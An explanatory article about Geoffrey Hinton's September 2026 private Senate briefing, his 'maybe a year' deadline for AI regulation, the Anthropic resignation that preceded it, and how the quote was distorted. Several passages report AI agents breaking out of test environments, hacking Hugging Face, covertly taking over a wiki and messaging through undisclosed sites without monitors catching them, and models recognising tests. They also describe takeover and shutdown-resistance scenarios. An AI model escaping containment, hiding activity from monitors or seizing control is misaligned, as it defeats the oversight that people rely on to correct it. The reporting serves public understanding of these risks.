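# Geoffrey Hinton's Senate briefing of September 16, 2026, and his warning that Congress has about a year to set limits on AI

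## Why senators were called to a private briefing on AI

On September 16, 2026, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton spoke to a group of US senators about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, had called the private meeting a week earlier. Hinton warned that Congress had "maybe a year" to put safety limits on the most advanced AI systems. The deadline drew attention partly because it came from Hinton and partly because, eight days earlier, a young researcher had quit the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction. Senior people at the company had agreed with the researcher.

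### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton, born in London in 1947, is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He has spent his career on artificial neural networks, the technology behind nearly all current AI. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, called nodes, each of which holds a number. The nodes influence one another through connections of varying strength. Training adjusts these strengths, example after example, until the network gives good answers, so nobody has to write out the rules for the task. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularised backpropagation, a training method that works backwards from an error to find how much each connection contributed to it. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest with a network called AlexNet, and much of the field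 took up neural networks afterwards. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) awarded Hinton and John Hopfield of Princeton that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made this kind of machine learning possible. Hinton received his share for the Boltzmann machine, a 1980s network that uses tools from statistical physics. After training on examples, it can sort images or produce new examples of the same kind of pattern.

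Hinton worked part-time at Google for a decade and left in 2023. He wrote then that he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and added that Google had acted very responsibly. CNN's report on his departure also described how his forecasts had changed. In a 2021 speech, he had called the prospect of robots taking over "a very long way off". By 2023, he said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or more, but no longer did. His past error about timing, which was to expect slower progress than came, is relevant to judging his new deadline.

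### What the words mean

The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Most people know them as chatbots. Each is built around a large language model, a neural network that was trained on an enormous amount of text and produces text in reply.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line (a window where programmers type commands to a computer). In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes an agent as an ordinary program running in a loop. The program sends a language model a description of the goal and the current situation, and asks for the next step. It carries out whatever step the model returns, records the result and repeats. Millions of software developers use agents like this every day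 to write and fix code, mostly without serious problems. Newport sees the danger in a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools, lack the model's usual refusals, face few or no checks on what they may execute, and run for days without supervision.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it. The route that most worries researchers is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research even better. Each round could be faster than the last, leaving people less and less time to check each new system.

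Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. When alignment fails in a weak system, people notice and fix it. Loss of control occurs when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes the feared version as a system that deceives its overseers, copies itself, evades safeguards and resists being shut down.

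People in the field often estimate their personal probability of an AI catastrophe, which they call p(doom). The numbers are hard to compare because "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or humanity losing its say over society. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks the outcome is much less likely than nuclear war. Hinton's own range, 10% to 20%, is in the middle of these views. Estimates so far apart can't come from a shared method, so it is safest to read each one as an expression of how worried that person is.

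### The resignation of September 8

Unease inside the companies had been growing all summer, and it was public before Jacob Coxon wrote anything. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. On Sunday, September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky, and that he favoured voluntary slowdowns and binding rules.

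On the evening of September 8, Coxon, who was 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that AI's own developers sincerely believed it might kill everyone before the decade was over.

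He viewed his two employers differently. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he considered the safety work at both companies too weak for the pressure it was under, not fake. He also objected to private companies deciding on their own whether to build such systems.

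In the interview behind Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also said that colleagues' "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pressing on. He described what his colleagues believed and explained that the models now recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the tests harder to trust. He did not expose any misconduct, although the headline calls him a whistleblower.

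Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Employees there receive their first shares after six months, so he left with none, though he kept his stake in OpenAI.

The posts drew far more views than those about any earlier resignation of this kind. An Associated Press report, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), said they reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios reported more than 115 million views on September 9. By September 13 the count was 169 million, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), which puts this at 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, an earlier departure over safety. The Associated Press probably overstated the number of people reached, because X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, and one person can account for several.

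Fortune (2026) suggested a few possible reasons why Coxon's statement stood out. The Hugging Face incident had given the public a concrete case of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. People were already anxious about jobs and about how much electricity data centres use. And within a day, a senior person at Anthropic had said that Coxon was right.

That person was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team. He replied on X that "Jacob is correct here" and added, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, then wrote in a personal capacity that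 more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that researchers so far had only methods that could "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Hubinger considered the risk from present models low, a qualification that PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) noted but most retellings dropped. He was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that builds smarter versions of itself, a process that, in words quoted by the British radio station Gaydio, "is happening faster than we thought". His 10% figure was not calculated from past cases, as an airline's accident rate is, and inside a lab such a figure can be shorthand for very great uncertainty about something without precedent. Other researchers had given comparable estimates, however. Nolan recalls a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or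 something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI.

Other prominent people publicly supported Coxon within days. Almost a week before he met the senators, Hinton told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had long expected a fairly gradual and manageable transition. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and announced that he was returning to OpenAI to work on reducing it. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to continue building AI.

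Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suspected that some of the messaging about AI's dangers was "PR and marketing", since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. That suspicion is reasonable for executives, because calling a product dangerously powerful can make it seem more valuable. It does not fit Coxon well, since he left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares and was asking other researchers to consider doing something similar. Newport was skeptical on technical grounds, because he does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. But he was, if anything, angrier at the companies than Coxon was, and he asked whether it was now Congress's turn to act.

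### The reaction in Congress

By September 11, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Sen. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee, a temporary panel on AI. Ideas for legislation ranged from requiring a kill switch, a means of shutting down an AI model, to the outright ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar of Texas favoured. Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and wrote that the country needs AI to flourish.

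The leaders who decide what reaches a vote showed much less interest. Solender found no sign that Republican leaders considered the matter urgent, and many Democrats spoke of it as something for 2027, if they won a majority in November. Democrats were also divided. The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Paul Williams, who directs a think tank called the Center for Public Enterprise, noted in a round-up of criticism published by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months.

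### Sanders's letter

Sanders acted faster than most of his colleagues. He had spent August urging the heads of the AI companies to stop building machines that people cannot control. On the afternoon of September 9, less than a day after Coxon's posts, the Axios reporter Maria Curi, who had seen the letter, reported that he had sent senators a "Dear Colleague" letter, the kind members of Congress send one another. He wrote that AI had been getting enormous attention in recent weeks, "for obvious reasons", and pointed to Coxon's post. "Congress needs SERIOUS discussions about this issue", he wrote, so he would hold a private briefing with "some of the leading experts in the world", open to senators of both parties. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, gave the time as 4 to 5 p.m. on September 16, on Capitol Hill.

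The stated purpose was to discuss "this recent incident and the extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". It is not quite clear which incident he meant. In Curi's account, the phrase comes shortly after the reference to Coxon, which suggests the resignation. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* took it to mean the hacking of Hugging Face. One of the three speakers had investigated the hack, which gives that reading some support.

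The event was a briefing, though some outlets called it a hearing, and the difference affects what anyone can know about it. Committees hold hearings, normally in public, and witnesses testify for the record. Any senator can arrange a briefing, which can't advance a bill and doesn't require a published transcript.

Three people were to speak: Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. In 2023 the institute published an open letter, eventually signed by more than 30,000 people, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He could make the case for stopping. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently of the companies that build them, and she could tell senators about the Hugging Face hack from her own investigation. She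 and her two co-authors on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises working out what its agents had done.

The speakers included nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The Next Web described them as people with no direct stake in how the rules turn out. No financial stake has been reported, but Tegmark's institute campaigns for particular rules. All three speakers had also publicly warned for years about AI escaping human control. According to an earlier Common Dreams profile of the speakers, Cotra wrote in 2022 that unchecked development would probably end in a "full-blown AI takeover". Sanders invited no one who thought the danger was overstated.

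The Senate had already met privately about AI in 2023, in a series of sessions called the AI Insight Forums, where senators asked technology executives what rules they could accept. A bipartisan Senate report that followed in 2024 largely avoided the question of a threat to humanity, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), and a few lawmakers, including the Utah Republican Mitt Romney, said at the time that they wanted restrictions on the most dangerous outcomes.

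## What happened on September 16 and how it was reported

Hinton briefed senators behind closed doors at the US Capitol on the afternoon of Wednesday, September 16. He then talked to journalists. A photograph of him with the journalists illustrates Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, which Fortune published ten days later. Many basic details of the briefing, including who attended, do not seem to be public.

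### Inside the room

Nobody appears to have published a list or count of the senators who attended, and their party split is unknown. Sanders had invited both parties, and Curi called the briefing bipartisan a week before it took place. Fox Business also called it bipartisan afterwards, which may mean that Republicans came or that the outlet was repeating the invitation's description.

The briefing was planned for an hour, which left room for ten-minute talks and half an hour of questions, or for longer talks and hardly any questions. No account has emerged of how the time was divided or whether the meeting ran over.

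The only direct evidence of what the speakers told the senators is Hinton's later statement that he or a colleague had compared AI regulation with the way the government checks the safety of medicines. Tegmark gave Fox an interview within three days of the briefing, but he talked about the mood in Washington and the rules he wanted. No account has come out of the remarks by Cotra, who had first-hand knowledge of the Hugging Face hack.

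The Next Web had suggested beforehand that she might also describe how OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it for two months without any monitoring system catching them. Two outside researchers discovered it by searching the internet, and in the week of the invitation six research groups reported that the agents had passed messages through at least ten other sites that nobody had disclosed. The Next Web thought that senators who heard this directly would worry less about how capable the systems were and more about who was watching them. It also expected a pause in AI development to come up, since Sanders had already introduced a bill for one. These were reasonable guesses about the agenda, but they are not evidence of what the speakers said.

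The Next Web pointed out that senators felt less pressure to perform for the cameras because the meeting was private. A senator can more easily ask a basic question or admit to being frightened when nobody is filming. But outsiders can't check the speakers' recollections against a recording.

### "Maybe a year"

The best-known words of the day probably come from Hinton's conversation with journalists. According to Ma, he told reporters after the briefing that Congress "may only have one year left" to impose safety measures. The quoted words are Ma's paraphrase, based on an NBC News report with a title to the effect that the "godfather of AI" was warning Congress it had maybe a year left to regulate AI.

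"Maybe a year" is the phrase most likely to be Hinton's own wording. Outlets in Turkey and Greece put its equivalent in quotation marks, and the Washington Sun used the same words in its headline material. Ma gives neither the rest of the sentence nor the question Hinton was answering, so it is unclear how the deadline came up. A reporter might have asked how long Congress had, in which case the idea of a deadline was the reporter's and Hinton only gave a rough estimate. Hinton might have raised the deadline himself, which would suggest that he had thought about it beforehand. Or the reporter might have asked when AI would become uncontrollable, and Hinton might have turned his answer into advice to Congress.

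The Washington Sun reported instead that Hinton told lawmakers, not reporters, and its opening sentence said "a year or two" where the headline material said "maybe a year". He could easily have said much the same thing both inside and outside the briefing, and the two time frames might come from different occasions, or the writer might have rounded. The extra year would matter a good deal to Congress. Counting from the briefing, a one-year deadline falls in September 2027, less than nine months after the next Congress convenes, while a two-year deadline would give that Congress most of its term.

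The evidence suggests that Hinton gave the warning to journalists after the closed meeting, not to senators during it. Ma's account says so explicitly, and two foreign reports agree. Kaya (2026), in *"Yapay zekânın babası"ndan insanlığa ürküten uyarı*, a report for the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit, placed the warning after the meeting. Fourlis (2026), in *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*, a report for HuffPost Greece, wrote that Hinton gave it as he left. Headlines in which he "warns Congress" don't contradict this, because people often address Congress through the press. But since these accounts place the warning after the meeting, there is no firm evidence that any senator had the chance to question him about the figure.

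### How the wording changed as it spread

Outlets abroad reported the remark within a day or two. The American edition of the South Korean newspaper Herald Economy had reported it by September 17, in *안전장치 시한 고작 1년?* (이, 2026). Two more Turkish outlets followed on September 18, Ensonhaber with *Geoffrey Hinton* (Sönmez, 2026) and Manşet Haber with *Nobel ödüllü Hinton'dan yapay zekâ için bir yıllık uyarı* (Demirel, 2026). The Malayalam-language Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported it on September 21, in *AI-യെ നിയന്ത്രണ വിധേയമാക്കണോ?* (2026). The table gives the key words of each version, translated into English where necessary.

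| Report | Date | Key words | What the year measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 이, Herald Economy | September 17 | Headline: "Deadline for safeguards a mere year?" | Time to act |
| Sönmez, Ensonhaber | September 18 | Summary: only a year may be left for safeguards "before we completely lose control" | Time to act, with loss of control afterwards |
| Demirel, Manşet Haber | September 18 | Headline: "one-year warning" | Unstated |
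| Kaya, Yeni Akit | September 18 | Headline: "Maybe only 1 year left!" | Unstated in the headline; time to act in the summary |
| Mathrubhumi | September 21 | Summary: AI "could bypass human control within a year" | Time until AI escapes control |
| Fourlis, HuffPost Greece | September 22 | Headline: "a year, maybe" left to set limits | Time to act |
| Ma, Fortune | September 26 | Text: "may only have one year left" | Time to act |

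Most of these outlets kept some sign of doubt, though in the Korean headline it is only a question mark. Demirel's headline has no hedge, but the page's address still contains the Turkish for "only a year may be left", so an editor may have shortened an earlier version. Hinton said "maybe" about how long Congress had. Mathrubhumi's English summary instead uses "could" about whether AI will escape, and presents the year as a firm limit.

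Mathrubhumi's summary turns the deadline for acting into the date of the disaster, which is a more serious change than the loss of a "maybe". If Congress does have a year in which rules would still work, control might not slip away until two or five years later, because a law takes time to write and enforce, and because a system may be past correcting well before it does any visible harm.

If no AI system has escaped human control by September 2027, a prediction that one would do so within a year will have been wrong. Hinton could still defend his actual claim about Congress by replying that the chance to prevent a later loss of control had passed, but this also makes his claim much harder to test than the distorted one. Readers who see only the distorted version will probably conclude in a year's time that he raised a false alarm.

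The confusion is understandable because Hinton seems to have given the deadline and the warning about losing control close together. The Korean headline quotes him as warning that AI will get out of control unless people do something, and the headline over Sönmez's story attributes nearly the same sentence to him. Sönmez's summary combines this warning with the deadline in the right order, with a year for safeguards first and then the loss of control they are meant to prevent. Without the mention of safeguards, it would read as a prediction that control will be lost in a year. Mathrubhumi's page contains both meanings, with one headline about having only a year to bring AI under control and another about AI getting out of human control in only a year.

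Kaya's report has a similar gap between headline and summary. The summary places the remark after the meeting, keeps "maybe a year" in quotation marks, ties it to putting safeguards in place, and gives Hinton's reason, that AI can now help build more advanced AI. The headline calls it a frightening warning "to humanity" and doesn't explain what the year is for, so someone who reads only the headline could think humanity has a year to live.

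Fourlis's headline in HuffPost Greece keeps both the hedge and the right meaning, but the AI-generated list of key points beside the article contains errors. The list, which appears with a notice that such lists may contain inaccuracies, drops the "maybe" from the warning that Congress has a year. It also credits Hinton with proposing a law to build shutdown mechanisms into advanced models, and Sen. Rand Paul is described as objecting to Hinton's proposal. The bill was Sen. John Kennedy's, and Paul blocked it on Tuesday, the day before Hinton met the senators. Hinton had told CNN that week that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026).

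The Fox Business article *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) is mainly about Tegmark, and the deadline isn't in its headline or summary.

The number of outlets adds little to the evidence that Hinton used these exact words. Ma relied on NBC News, and the foreign reports are so similar that several probably drew on the same English-language story. The seven reports are better treated as repetitions of one or two original reports than as independent accounts.

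### How the senators took it

No senator's comments on leaving the briefing seem to have been made public. The known accounts of the senators' reaction come from two of the people who were trying to persuade them.

Tegmark told Fox that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. Besides the briefing, the Fox article cited a conference that had featured both Sanders and Steve Bannon, the far-right media host. An alliance that broad is unusual, and it supports Tegmark's view that worry about AI doesn't follow party lines. It is weaker evidence that concern is spreading in Congress, because Bannon has no vote there and Sanders was already concerned about AI. Tegmark also called for an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether medicines can be sold in the United States.

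Hinton gave a more specific account in an interview with The Atlantic on September 24, saying that the comparison with drug regulation had resonated with lawmakers at the briefing. Ma's report of the interview doesn't include how Hinton could tell. A few senators may have nodded, asked how such an agency would work, or offered to draft a bill, so it is unclear how successful the comparison was.

Both men wanted this kind of regulation, so they had a reason to notice agreement and to talk about it afterwards. The audience was probably also favourable, because senators choose which briefings to attend, and those who came to this one were likely to be more worried about AI than the average senator. Hinton's remark is decent evidence that the drug comparison came up and that some of the listeners liked it, but weak evidence about the Senate as a whole.

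Independent reporting supports the idea that the mood had shifted, but suggests that the change began before the briefing. Earlier the same day, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported for NPR that lawmakers were showing a broader willingness to regulate AI, though perhaps not quickly. The News International noted that Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity had already come up on the Senate floor. OpenAI had spent the previous week asking Congress for mandatory national safety rules, built around requirements that it said it already met. Meanwhile, The Next Web observed, a political fund financed by OpenAI's president was spending money to oppose state regulation.

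So much else was going on that it is hard to credit the briefing with any particular change of mind. A list of attendees would help, because it would allow a comparison of what they and their absent colleagues did in the following weeks.

The next firm news from the Senate, on September 29, was discouraging for the speakers. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published by Semafor, reported that negotiations between the parties had stalled. It was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the November election, let alone pass one. Tegmark may still have been right that more senators were worried.

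## Hinton's case for a deadline of about a year

Nobody has reported Hinton making his full case on September 16. Its parts appear in his remarks that day, two interviews in the following weeks, and earlier talks and testimony from 2025 and 2026.

International Business Times' *The 'Godfather of AI' Warns Time Is Running Out For Congress* (2026) has the fullest wording of the deadline, quoting Hinton as giving Congress "maybe a year, but not much more than a year". Hinton added that predictions for the arrival of superintelligence had shrunk from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and that many researchers now expect it in only a few.

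The International Business Times article places these words inside the closed briefing, whereas Ma and Fourlis place the warning after it. Ma and the article link to the same NBC News report, so either one of them misread it or Hinton said much the same thing twice. The senators may therefore have heard the figure, although Ma's account alone suggests they did not.

### The argument step by step

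At its strongest, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI has begun to design better AI. Hinton told reporters this after the briefing on September 16.
2. Systems much smarter than people may therefore be only a few years away. He cited that forecast in September, but his quoted remarks don't spell out the "therefore". The connection is clearer in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview he gave on October 6.
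3. People probably can't keep control of a system much smarter than they are, unless it cares about them. He said most of this to The Atlantic on September 24, and had argued it in earlier talks.
4. Nobody knows yet how to make such a system care, and companies competing for profit won't put that first. This comes from his testimony in Ottawa on February 26, which the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026) records in full.
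5. Limits must therefore be in force before such systems exist, and Congress has about a year to set them. The deadline is from September. The idea that safety has to come first is in the February testimony.

Hinton said that AI is designing AI, which is only partly true so far. Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, described the situation more exactly in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, two weeks after the briefing. He told a Senate subcommittee that AIs write almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, but that the companies are only starting to train AIs to do the whole research process.

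Hinton's own experience is similar. Huxiu reports that he discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, OpenAI's model, which designed an experiment, ran the code and returned results in minutes. This used to take a week. He still had to choose the idea and judge what the results meant. But a researcher who gets answers in minutes can try many more ideas, including ways to improve AI, so progress can speed up well before AI research stops needing people.

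How much AI development speeds up depends on what else is scarce. When a Canadian senator asked in February what might slow AI down, Hinton named chips and energy as the main limits and said the field might also need new scientific ideas. He doubted the view that developers are running out of cheap training data but wouldn't rule it out.

*The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Hinton explained his doubt at a conference in New York in May. He said a model can reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, which shows, without any new data, that something needs correcting. He compared this with AlphaGo, a program that imitated expert players of the board game Go at first, then far surpassed them once it generated its own training data.

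This argument is most convincing where a computer can check the answer, as in games and mathematics. Elsewhere, a contradiction shows that some belief is wrong but not which one, and finding out may take an experiment. AI systems may also produce research ideas faster than people do, but that doesn't speed up the construction of power stations or chip factories to the same degree. AI's help in designing AI makes a timeline of only a few years plausible, but doesn't guarantee it.

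Hinton told The Atlantic that an AI much smarter than people would often "take control away from us because that's the way to get stuff done". The AI doesn't have to be malicious. Control helps with almost any task, so an AI may adopt it as a subgoal, an intermediate aim that it chooses itself to help reach the goal it was given. His example of an AI assigned to reduce carbon dioxide starts from the same idea. That idea also fits his remarks to CNN about kill switches, as reported by The News International, since a system able to take control could presumably stop people from switching it off.

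He supports this by saying that there are very few cases of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one. When he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" in August 2025, the only example he gave was a baby controlling its mother. Evolution gave mothers those instincts, and he told the Canadian senators that nobody knows whether engineers can build them into AI.

The comparison is suggestive, but people build AI and choose its training, and chimpanzees had no such control over human beings. Hinton relies on that difference himself when he says that developers could still make AI that cares about people.

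The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the New York talk on other grounds. He wrote that researchers are making interactive fiction that predicts the language of real beings, and are not making beings. Lichtenberg thinks much of the urgency disappears if Hinton is wrong about this. That seems too strong, because Marcus's objection, as Lichtenberg presents it, concerns inner experience, and a system that is good at pursuing goals can take over a computer network without having any.

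Hinton's case for hurrying depends on his claim that nobody has a solution. In February he estimated that perhaps 1% of AI researchers, or fewer, work on how people could live with something more intelligent than themselves. If they don't find the answer before such systems arrive, he said, "we're toast". In New York he blamed the incentives, saying that someone with stock options would build one huge computer and get on with it, while someone who cared about humanity's future would try many approaches in the hope of developing better beings.

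Congress can require tests, pay for research or slow the companies down, all of which would give researchers more time, but a law can't itself provide a solution. The argument therefore depends on researchers finding one with the extra time, and Hinton says he doesn't know whether one exists.

### What the year measures

The year could be the time left until superintelligence, until nobody can interrupt AI's self-improvement, or until AI companies are too powerful to regulate, and these could happen years apart.

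Hinton gave Congress one year, but in the same remarks he said that many researchers expect superintelligence in a few years, so the deadline evidently refers to something other than its arrival. Kokotajlo's forecast is similar. He guesses there is about a 50% chance that companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, which is how he expects them to reach superintelligence.

Hinton worries about the companies' power. He told the Canadian senators that technology firms lobby against regulation much as oil companies do, and that when human rights compete with big companies' profits, "we know who wins out". Tech Policy Press (2026) reported that he raised the concentration of power with state legislators in Chicago in July. But none of his reported remarks from September connects the deadline of about a year with corporate power. The International Business Times wrote that Congress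 was running out of time before losing the ability to regulate, which could suggest a connection, but this is the outlet's summary and not a quotation.

Self-improvement is the argument that best fits a deadline of about a year. Hinton told reporters that "AI is designing better AI", that it would get out of control unless people did something, and that "We need to slow down". Kokotajlo described how people could lose the ability to interrupt the process while still having the authority to. Today they are like managers with AI employees. Once AI does all the research, they would be more like the board of a company made up entirely of AIs, relying on explanations the AIs write as the work keeps speeding up. The board could still order a halt, but it would have to know that one was needed. Hinton didn't say that this point was exactly a year away.

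Hinton's figures make most sense if he counted back from the arrival of superintelligence. If superintelligence is three years away, and an agency needs two years after a law passes to hire staff, develop tests and start enforcing the rules, Congress has one year to pass the law. Hinton hasn't published this calculation, but it would explain how he could mention "a few years" and "a year" so close together.

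Huxiu's account of the October interview supports this reading, because it describes the time left as time for regulation, safety tests and society to catch up. It puts that time at one or two years, but three weeks earlier Hinton had said "not much more than a year", so the deadline is a rough expression of urgency.

### How his estimates have changed

The predictions Hinton described in September grew shorter over time, much as his own had, and both began at 30 to 50 years. In 2023 he said AI might reason better than people within five years, but he also gave a range of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. In a 2025 interview, reported in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he put the chance of AI taking control at 10% to 20%.

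| Date | What he was estimating | Estimate | Reason he gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2023 | Time until AI is smarter than people | 30 to 50 years or more | The starting point |
| 2023 | Time until AI reasons better than people | Perhaps 5 years, possibly 20 | Language models had become unexpectedly good |
| 2025 | Chance of AI taking control | 10% to 20% | Nobody can be sure what a smarter system will want |
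| February 2026 | Time until AI is more intelligent than people | Within 20 years | Most experts believe it |
| May 2026 | Chance of human extinction within 30 years | 10% to 20% | Companies are racing to build the smartest AI |
| September 2026 | Time until superintelligence | Only a few years | Many researchers now expect it |
| September 2026 | Time for Congress to act | Maybe a year | AI is designing better AI |
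| October 2026 | Time to prepare rules and tests | One or two years | AI is helping to develop the next AI |

Hinton told Canadian senators that ten years earlier nobody, not even an enthusiast like him, would have predicted today's language models. He also argued in 2023 that digital networks have an advantage over brains, because many copies of a network can learn from different data and share what they have learned.

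The earliest date in his forecast has hardly changed since 2023. The low end was then five years, which meant 2028, and "only a few years" from September 2026 means 2028 or soon after. The deadline feels much closer mainly because three years have passed.

The difference between Hinton's statements in February and September is harder to explain. The dates are consistent, since something that happens in three years also happens within 20. But in February he called the threat to humanity's existence "longer-term" and said the most urgent problem was corrupted elections, followed by unemployment. He also told the senators that he didn't believe in slowing AI down, because it has too many good uses for that to be possible.

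Less than seven months later, Hinton wanted to slow AI development. Wood (2026) reported his new position in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* two days before the briefing, when the heads of several large AI companies had just called for a slower pace too. Their support may have made a slowdown look more achievable, but the reason Hinton gave on September 16 was that AI had reached the point of designing better AI. He still didn't want development to stop. He told The Atlantic that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, which is hard to reconcile with his call for a slowdown eight days earlier.

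Hinton's estimate of the probability of disaster barely changed. It was 10% to 20% in 2025 and again in May 2026, although the first figure was for AI taking control and the second for extinction. In September he called 10% a reasonable estimate. If superintelligence had come much closer and nobody had found a way to control it, the risk should have gone up. His estimate didn't, which suggests it is too rough to reflect such changes. Hinton might agree, since Wood reports that he called the risk of losing control significant and said the experts are guessing at the odds.

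Hinton told the Canadian senators that forecasting exponential progress is like looking into fog, where nearby things are clear and then a wall comes down. He also admitted that his 2016 prediction that AI would cause unemployment among radiologists had not come true. AI did enter radiology, but demand for scans grew and radiologists kept their jobs. He overestimated how quickly AI would affect work, though he has also underestimated how quickly its abilities would grow.

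Hinton has continued to issue warnings since the briefing. In November he predicted an AI "Chernobyl" in an interview with Kennedy (2026), published as *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

### Does the year have to be right?

The conclusion can hold even if the date is wrong. It depends on there being a substantial chance that limits passed later would come too late, and on the limits doing some good. The following example shows how these two conditions work together, using illustrative numbers. Only the 10% comes from Hinton, as the low end of his range.

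Suppose there is a 20% chance that limits will be too late if Congress waits another year. Without limits in time, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, and limits in time would remove a tenth of that risk. A catastrophe costs $1,000 trillion, very roughly ten years of world output. Acting this year instead of next costs $0.2 trillion, mostly in delayed products and the expense of complying. The expected benefit of acting this year is then:

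0.20 × 0.10 × 0.10 × $1,000 trillion = $2 trillion

That is ten times the cost. The table changes one or two of the assumptions at a time.

| Assumption changed | Expected benefit ($ trillion) | Cost ($ trillion) | Net ($ trillion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 0.2 | +1.8 |
| Only a 5% chance that waiting is too late | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| Waiting is certainly too late | 10 | 0.2 | +9.8 |
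| Limits remove 0.5% of the risk | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Waiting is certainly too late, but limits do nothing | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Acting early costs $3 trillion | 2 | 3 | −1 |

With the other numbers unchanged, acting this year is worthwhile as long as the chance of being too late is above 2%. The date can be quite wrong without changing that conclusion, because the loss is so enormous. Such a large loss also calls for some caution, because anyone who adds the lives of all future generations to it can justify almost any law, even a very weak one.

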